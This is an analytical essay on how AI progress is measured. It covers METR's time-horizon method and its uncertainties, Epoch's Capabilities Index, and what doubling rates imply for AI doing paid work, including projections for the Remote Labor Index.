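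Published tests provide very little evidence about how much physical work robots can do. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sorts public benchmarks by O\*NET work activity, lists 87 for analysing data or information as of June 2026 but only one for controlling machines and processes. Wang and colleagues looked for robot benchmarks to include in their study and added two, but found that many of the others test only basic movements, such as grasping or pushing an object. When robots are given written instructions, these are often as simple as "pick up trash".

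A robot with a perfect score on such a test might still be unable to clean a hotel room, which requires stripping a bed, noticing a stain and working around a guest's belongings. A low score wouldn't mean that machines do no physical work, since factories have used robots for decades on tasks simple and repetitive enough to set up in advance. None of the coverage figures in the previous sections comes from a robot doing a whole piece of paid work. Anyone who needs a number for physical work should use a wide range and report the result for computer-based work separately, so that the guess about robots doesn't affect it.

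## How improvement rates are measured

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires comparing models released years apart, which a single benchmark usually can't do. An old model may fail nearly everything on a hard test and a new one may pass nearly everything on an easy test, so neither test shows how far apart the two models are. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours on one scale. Epoch AI avoids it by linking the results of dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

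### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has four steps.

1. Time people on the tasks. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. Picking out the right kind of file from a list of four took about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a simulation took nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Where nobody had a usable time, the researchers estimated one.
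2. Run each AI agent on each task about eight times and mark every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each agent, fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Plot each model's horizon against its release date, and work out how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve in the third step is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. It can be written as

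chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is, which is why *h* is the 50% time horizon. The fitting procedure tries different values of *h* and β until the curve matches the agent's results as closely as possible.

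The same curve gives the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

Release dates are used only in the last step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's release date does not affect its measured horizon, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

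### Horizons and doubling times

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

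GPT-2's figure comes from Kwa and colleagues' original set of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR introduced a revised set of 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The revision alone changed some horizons substantially. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes, the figure quoted earlier, to the 3 hours 34 minutes in the table.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are around four months, as is the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

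Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore give the period it covers. The 89-day figure uses only the most recent models, so a few unusually good or bad results can shift it more than they would shift the figure for the whole series.

Small errors in the horizons themselves matter much less. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. Correcting the largest of these errors cuts the horizon by 20%, or about a third of one doubling. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles nearly eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025, so the correction would lengthen the doubling time to only about 93 days.

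Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks in the set would make every model's horizon too long but hardly change the doubling time. This argument fails if the errors grow with task length. According to a note that one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR, most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

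### How precise a horizon is

The intervals around single models are very wide. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it is unclear whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

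Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to include. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes in an analysis METR published in March 2026, which left out the roughly 15% of tasks whose details are public. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the drop probably shows how much a few long tasks can change the estimate.

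The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it drops below 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

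Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely than others to be overestimates, because some look longest only because of measurement error. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. Most of these adjustments shorten recent horizons, and most stay inside the published intervals.

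The 80% horizon is even less certain. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate. For Opus 4.6 it was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The gap may be exaggerated, since alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so they are not independent evidence of a trend.

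### The 16-hour ceiling and the November update

None of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so METR has little evidence for measuring an agent that can do most of the long ones. Agents with true horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours might get similar results. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The last row of the table is therefore a lower limit, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

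METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes tasks METR thinks would take people far longer than those in the old set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

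The new round also includes tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both exercises are closer to much professional work than writing a program that either runs or doesn't, but they are harder to place on a scale of hours.

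### What a horizon doesn't measure

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon doesn't apply to all work. METR expects horizons for other economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, as discussed in the next section.

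Even within software, METR's hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project. The tasks come with complete instructions and require no prior knowledge, so that people and agents start on equal terms. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small set of real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio applied to all the tasks, work that takes a newcomer 12 hours, the figure for Opus 4.6, would take an insider between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

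Recent figures from inside an AI company roughly match that calculation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The type of work made a large difference, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

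Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these show that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do with real research. He is right that they overstate it, though METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. His argument about speed is more serious. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

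Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is compatible with a doubling time of four months but doesn't establish it, and researchers may have given the agents a different mix of work by October. Kwa and colleagues rated each of their own tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the tidier ones. Messiness may therefore distort METR's horizons more than its doubling times, but the evidence comes from tasks that are still much tidier than most jobs.

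### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human times. It estimates how capable a model is from its scores on many benchmarks, using the formula

score = logistic(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and logistic(*x*) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

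Suppose two tests each have a steepness of 1. An older model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. A newer model that has taken only the hard test scores 88%, so it is 2 units above the hard test and 3 units above the older model. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score over 99% on the easy test. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores from roughly 200 models and 50 benchmarks together.

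This lets the index compare models that have never taken the same test, and it covers much more than software. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the result is harder to interpret than a number of hours. Epoch chose the scale's zero and the size of a point for convenience. It originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that the same model scored 150.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the same scale, and a year's progress at this rate is about three fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

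### Why one line is straight and the other curves

A chart of the index since 2024 looks like a straight line, while a chart of time horizons looks like an exponential curve. This difference comes mostly from the units, not from a disagreement between the two organisations about AI progress.

The two formulas are nearly the same. METR's curve can be written as logistic(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the human time. Log *h* takes the place of the model's capability, and log *t* that of the test's difficulty. If a model's horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the increases in hours grow, but the logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so it plots as a straight line.

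*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) shows that, on METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. The same test results give a roughly straight line when plotted as a share and an exponential when plotted in hours, so whether AI appears to improve steadily or exponentially depends on the unit.

### Whether the units mean anything

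Lewis builds on an argument by Lizka Vaintrob that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. For example, a high-jump competition might have 20 bars spaced evenly between 1.50 and 1.60 metres, but only five between 1.60 and 2.00. An athlete who improves by 5 centimetres a year clears ten more bars a year at first, and then less than one a year. Judged by her score, her progress has stalled, but only the spacing of the bars has changed. Anyone can check this in high jump with a tape measure, but there is no equivalent for mathematical or coding ability, where the benchmark's builder decided where to put the bars.

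The index estimates the spacing from the scores themselves, which requires assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape. If they don't, Lewis argues, the data still show which model is ahead but not by how much. He compares this with IQ. Psychologists set the scale so that scores have a bell-shaped distribution, so going from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 115 to 130 only by convention.

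Lewis thinks this could explain some of the speed-up that both measures show in 2024. Developers began releasing models trained to reason at length at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning came out. The newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would look faster once models reached the newer benchmarks. METR's task set similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and Lewis finds that progress sped up at around the point where they meet. The two measures might therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. Epoch has found the speed-up in other data too, including a group of mathematics benchmarks, but Lewis thinks the same explanation may apply there. He describes his evidence as far from conclusive.

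Lewis objects to time horizons because hours may be the wrong unit for ability. A fluent speaker might translate a letter in ten minutes and a second-year student in five hours, but few people would call the first 30 times better at the language. If the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady progress by AI will look like exponential growth when measured in hours. Treating hours as units of capability also has strange results. By Lewis's figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so an update released less than three months later would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

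Nguyen and Fithian provide more direct evidence that some doublings are harder than others. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used data from 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steeply. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version was also better than METR's at predicting results that weren't used to fit it. The best models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may have been less impressive than it looked.

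METR doesn't need to measure capability in the abstract, because an hour of skilled work is a real unit that anyone can check with a stopwatch and that employers pay for. "Agents can now do software tasks twice as long as they could in the summer" is meaningful whether or not agents are twice as clever. It would also still be true despite many of the errors in the horizons. If every task really took people a tenth as long as METR thinks, all the horizons would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Despite their criticisms, Nguyen and Fithian find that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

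Stretching or squeezing a scale also doesn't change the order of the models on it, so a clear lead on either measure is good evidence that one model is better than another. Lewis accepts this. He would probably choose money if he had to pick a unit for progress, since what people will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them.

### Which claims about speed hold up

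| Claim | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Yes, at tasks like METR's, if the gap is well outside the error | Yes, at benchmarks in general, if the gap is well outside the error |
| The measure doubles every four months | Yes, for METR's tasks over a stated period | No, because the zero is arbitrary |
| Progress was twice as fast this year as last year | Yes, if it means that the doubling time halved | Only if a point is worth the same at every level |
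| AI is twice as capable as it was a year ago | No | No |
| AI can do twice as much paid work as a year ago | No | No |

The last claim fails because neither measure starts from a list of paid work.

People now argue most about the third claim. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR described this as about two years of progress in one. The interval accounts for statistical error, but presumably not for the possibility that points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down.

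The speed-up also depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), thezvi accepts the result but grants that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR may well be right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the figure of 1.9 is best read as a rate on one company's index.

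## What an improvement rate says about the distance left

Predicting when AI will do most paid work requires more than a rate of improvement. METR's time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, but we would also need to know how long the horizon is for other kinds of work, how many more tasks AI can do after each doubling, and whether the tasks it still fails resemble the ones it has learned. People who argue that AI is close to doing most paid work often skip these questions. So do people who argue that it is far away, who usually start from how little AI can do today.

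### Similar speeds, very different levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, models could do tasks that take people roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and this time horizon was doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on operating ordinary programs or websites, horizons were growing about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes.

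A fiftyfold gap between the software and computer-use horizons is 5.6 doublings, which take almost two years at four months each. METR also puts computer use about two years behind. If both horizons keep doubling at the same speed, the delay stays at two years, but the gap in hours keeps growing. When the software horizon reaches 100 hours, the computer-use horizon would be two hours.

AI improves more slowly at other kinds of work. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. A hundredfold increase takes a little over two years at four months per doubling, but 11 years at Tesla's pace. METR calculated Tesla's rate from how far drivers reported travelling before they had to take over, and thinks that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead. Tesla's rate is therefore a poor guide to self-driving as a whole, but it shows that AI abilities don't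 all double every four months.

These levels are from early 2025 and are certainly out of date. If the horizon for computer use had kept doubling every four months since March 2025, it would now be a little over an hour. The original figures were also rough, because some benchmarks publish only an overall score, and METR assumed that success on them falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of a sample of failures, so part of the gap may have been due to clumsy tools that developers could fix.

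The speeds may also be less similar than they look. METR points out that people may build benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slow fields. Management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, hardly feature in any of the nine.

A horizon measured in one field can be badly misleading about others. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) cites a rough calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or even days, though they were useless for anything but chess. Ho also asks why, if AI could already do hour-long tasks in 2025, people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. He thinks the main problem was missing context. An AI system could write a good reply to a job enquiry, but it had no record of last week's conversation about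 the job or of whether its user wanted to hire anyone.

### How much a doubling adds

Even for work that has a horizon, doubling the horizon can mean AI gets much more of the work done or hardly any more. This is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success is 0 in log-odds, a 90% chance is about 2.2, and a 10% chance is about −2.2. On a logistic curve like METR's, each doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task.

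On METR's original tasks, that slope averages about 0.6 per doubling, so one doubling raises a task's chance of success from 50% to 65%. (The β in the earlier formula is measured per unit of natural logarithm, so the same curve has a β of about 0.87.) Mertens and colleagues, who ran the MIT survey of workers, re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length. That is 0.33 per doubling, which raises the chance from 50% to 58%.

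In their own survey, the slope was only 0.27 per tenfold increase, or about 0.08 per doubling, so a doubling raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 52%. The next table uses their slightly steeper estimate for the leading models, because the doubling time comes from the same calculation. The last column is for a task at which AI now succeeds half the time.

| Source of the slope | Log-odds per doubling | 50% becomes | Doubling time | Time to go from 50% to 90% |
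|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's average | 0.6 | 65% | 4 months | 15 months |
| METR's data, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 58% | 4 months | 27 months |
| MIT survey, leading models | 0.09 | 52% | 2.7 months | 5 years 4 months |

The survey has the fastest doubling time and by far the slowest gain in work done. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models' log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, and that they fall by 0.31 when a task is ten times longer. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.33 tenfold increases in task length a year. At a given success rate, then, the length of task that models can complete grows about 21-fold a year, doubling every 2.7 months. But a gain of 0.41 in log-odds only raises a 60% success rate to 69%. Across tasks of different lengths, the success rate rose 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

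Both figures are correct and are based on the same workers' grades. "The tasks AI can do are getting twenty times longer every year" sounds as if the economy is about to be transformed, while "AI does nine more tasks in every hundred" sounds like steady progress. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second, because a slight rise in a nearly flat curve would give an extremely short doubling time even though AI was doing almost no extra work.

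If the curve is steep, a pattern the researchers call "crashing waves", workers whose tasks are just beyond the horizon may see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a year or two. If it is flat, a pattern they call "rising tides", AI gets a little better at everything at once, so workers get more warning but fewer tasks are out of its reach. Progress can still be fast when the curve is flat. The researchers project that by 2030 leading models will succeed on 88% to 97% of most text-based tasks like those in the survey, with work just good enough to use without edits. They regard this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down.

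It isn't clear which slope is typical of paid work. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data to check whether those explained the difference, but the slope only fell from 1.08 to 0.99. They also considered whether workers' poor estimates of task length could have flattened their own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. Estimates by METR's researchers are within a factor of four 80% of the time, which implies they are typically off by a factor of about two, so 5.5 seems too large even for people filling in an online survey.

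They think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks usually have a right answer and theirs don't. Another possibility is that the survey made long tasks easier than the real projects they were based on. A model had about 700 words to deal with a scenario, whether it came from an hour's work or a week's, and writing 700 words about a week-long project may not be much harder than doing so about a short one. In that case, the slope for the real projects would be steeper than 0.27.

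Forecasters also can't safely use these curves to predict high reliability. Ho extended METR's curve for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and found that it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, gives about 20 seconds. The implied 99% horizon hadn't grown at all, even though the 50% horizon was twelve times as long. This probably reflects the curve more than Opus 4.6 itself, since METR has little data at that level of reliability, but it means that a rising 50% horizon is weak evidence about work that has to be right nearly every time.

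### Work without a horizon

METR treats a horizon as meaningless when most models lose less than 0.25 log-odds per doubling of task length. The MIT survey's slope is about a third of that. In 11 of its 22 occupation groups, including legal work and most manual trades, task length had no clear relationship to success.

Success rates on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, don't show the expected decline with project length either. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the professionals, success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. With at most 38 passes per model at the time, the Center could have missed a modest decline, but one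 as steep as METR's would have been hard to miss.

METR found the same thing when it tried other measures of size. The price of a freelance programming job had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. On questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right for clips of under two minutes and 67% right for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extrapolating from these scores would put the model's horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, but only because finding one fact in a long video isn't much harder than finding it in a short one.

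So a forecaster can't apply METR's four-month doubling time to freelance design work. If length doesn't make a project harder for AI, learning to handle longer projects doesn't bring an agent closer to completing the ones it fails. For that work, the relevant measure is how fast the pass rate changes.

### First steps

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, warned against another common argument, which treats an AI system's first success as evidence that it is on a path to complete success. For example, a system writes a passable legal memo, which no system could do before, and people conclude that it is on a path to doing all of a lawyer's work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later wrote about this as the *first-step fallacy*. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The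 first mistake about AI listed in the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is a version of this fallacy, the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

The monkey has made real progress, since it is higher than before. But it wrongly assumes that the method that got it up the tree will also take it the rest of the way.

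An essay from about 2023, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, explains why this is easy to get wrong. People discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers can't find out how a self-driving car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, or how it behaves around fire engines until it has driven enough miles to meet some. Nobody seems to have predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Each success revealed new problems, so the cars were still far behind schedule despite astonishing progress.

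The essay applied this to language models and expected human-level AI to take decades. It noted that the tasks AI was then mastering were limited in two ways: they needed no background knowledge of the particular job, and a qualified person could do them in a few minutes without going back to revise anything. The second limit no longer applies, because agents now finish programming tasks that take people many hours and involve a lot of backtracking. The first has held up better, since the tasks used by METR, GDPval and the MIT survey all come with the necessary information attached.

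That mixed record fairly reflects what the fallacy can and can't establish. In October 2025, the best agent passed six of the Index's 240 projects. Someone who pointed to the fallacy then would have been right that six passes didn't prove the rest would follow. They didn't prove the opposite either, and agents have since passed quite a lot of the rest. We can find out whether a first step leads to broader progress by checking whether success spreads to tasks unlike the first ones.

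The evidence by type of project is patchy. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that reports the Index's scores for November 2026, lists sound, images, reports and data retrieval as the kinds of project agents do best. Those were also the strongest areas at the launch. Projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D house that must look right from every side, are still among the hardest. The list may just repeat the launch description, though, and a breakdown of the newest passes by type of project would be much more informative than the total.

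### The middle task and the last task

An average rate of progress is also a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job. If a job has ten tasks of equal weight, AI can do most of the job once it has learned six, but one task that it is slow to learn can delay the whole job by decades. In the same way, one occupation that AI is slow to learn could delay the Forecasting Research Institute's date for AGI.

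Economists have two models of why the last task can matter so much. The O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 to explain differences between firms and countries, is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, the value of the finished work depends on the product of how well each task is done. If an AI system is 99% reliable at nine tasks and 20% reliable at the tenth, its average reliability is 91%, but it gets the whole job right only 18% of the time (0.99^9 × 0.20). Perfect reliability at the first nine tasks would raise that to 20%, while 60% reliability at the tenth would raise it to 55%.

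In a bottleneck model, a person does whatever AI can't, and the limit is her time. If AI takes over half of her hours at no cost, she can do twice as much work. If it takes over 90%, she can do ten times as much, and the maximum is

1 ÷ (1 − share of hours AI takes over)

If a worker's output is limited by the time she spends on tasks AI can't do, raising AI's share of her work from 90% to 95% doubles her output, while raising it from 0% to 5% adds only about 5%. Economists including Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have modelled whole economies in a similar way, with the essential things that are hardest to improve holding back growth. METR argues that the date on which AI automates the wider economy probably depends on progress in the last skills AI learns, but it had data on hardly any skills that AI was bad at.

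In the O-ring model, an AI system that is very bad at one task is nearly useless for the job, while in the bottleneck model it still makes the worker far more productive. Which model applies depends mainly on whether a person can easily take over the part the AI does badly. This is easy if the tenth task is phoning the client, but hard if the weakness is scattered through all the other tasks, as with an occasional false figure that someone can find only by checking everything. Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* suggests that scattered weaknesses are still common. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, partly because it falls well behind people in areas *within* many tasks, and he finds these gaps harder to describe than the simple errors of older models.

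Employers can also reorganize jobs. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change instead of disappearing, with AI doing the tasks it suits and workers keeping the rest. If ten people each spend a tenth of their time on the one task left to workers, an employer might replace them with one person who does only that task.

Which tasks to watch therefore depends on how the claim is worded. Whether AI can do "most economically valuable work", counted in tasks or wages, depends on tasks of middling difficulty, while people who object that AI still can't do some particular hard task are usually talking about the hardest ones. The claim that "AI can replace most workers" depends on the last tasks in each job, so a coverage figure of 60% or even 90% isn't enough to establish it.

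### Starting from what AI can't do

The opposite mistake is to conclude from low coverage today that high coverage must be a long way off. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters have made this mistake repeatedly. An influential 2013 economics paper assumed that computers could do only work that a programmer could spell out as a procedure. A few years later, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, which fit the systems of the day. Both descriptions went out of date when the technology changed. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images.

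Ege Erdil mainly argues against an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of US work by wages, and 23% of that would be worth paying to automate, so AI would take over 4.6% of all work. The total cost of that work would fall by about 15%, which would raise output by around 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better version of the chatbots of 2024. But the estimate keeps the 20% fixed for a decade, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that AI couldn't yet do when Acemoglu was writing.

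For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that a machine of a certain size can do them. He argues that AI companies already have enough computing power to match a brain and enough data for most tasks, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. He puts the computation needed to find one between the amount people have already used and an upper limit based on evolution, which is at least 15 factors of ten higher. If the requirement is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, and computation grows by three factors of ten by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is about 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure is probably well above 10% because developers have shortcuts that evolution didn't.

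The calculation is a good reason not to be certain that AI is far from doing most economically valuable tasks. It is much less useful for setting a date, because the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely, and it is the same for bookkeeping as for bricklaying. Erdil also accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level.

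In March 2025, when there was no good benchmark for remote work, he wrote that current systems would do very badly on one, and that a straight line through their scores might put success decades or centuries away. He thought that would be a silly way to forecast. His prediction of low scores could be checked seven months later, when the Remote Labor Index appeared with a top score of 2.5%.

### A projection for freelance projects

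By July 2026, about eight months after the launch, the Index's best score was 15.8%. There were two simple ways to project when agents would pass half the projects.

If the score rises at a constant 13.3 percentage points every eight months, agents will gain the remaining 34.2 points in about 21 months and reach 50% in spring 2028.

If the log-odds rise steadily, the arithmetic is

- log-odds at 2.5% = ln(0.025 ÷ 0.975) = −3.66
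- log-odds at 15.8% = ln(0.158 ÷ 0.842) = −1.67
- rise per month = 1.99 ÷ 8 = 0.25
- months from 15.8% to 50% = 1.67 ÷ 0.25 = about 7

That gives February 2027. For a score that starts near zero, steady growth in log-odds is usually a better assumption than a straight line, because it produces the slow start, fast middle and slow finish typical of benchmark scores. A straight line also eventually rises above 100%.

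| | Steady points | Steady log-odds | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 22% | 34% | 41.3% |
| Date for 50% | Spring 2028 | February 2027 | |

Welingelichte Kringen reports that Fable 5.2 had actually passed 41.3% of the projects by 10 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it. This replaces the 11% to 20% given earlier for mid-2026 as the best estimate of what agents can do on this kind of work. With the usual sampling error, the range is about 35% to 48%, so even the faster projection was slightly too slow.

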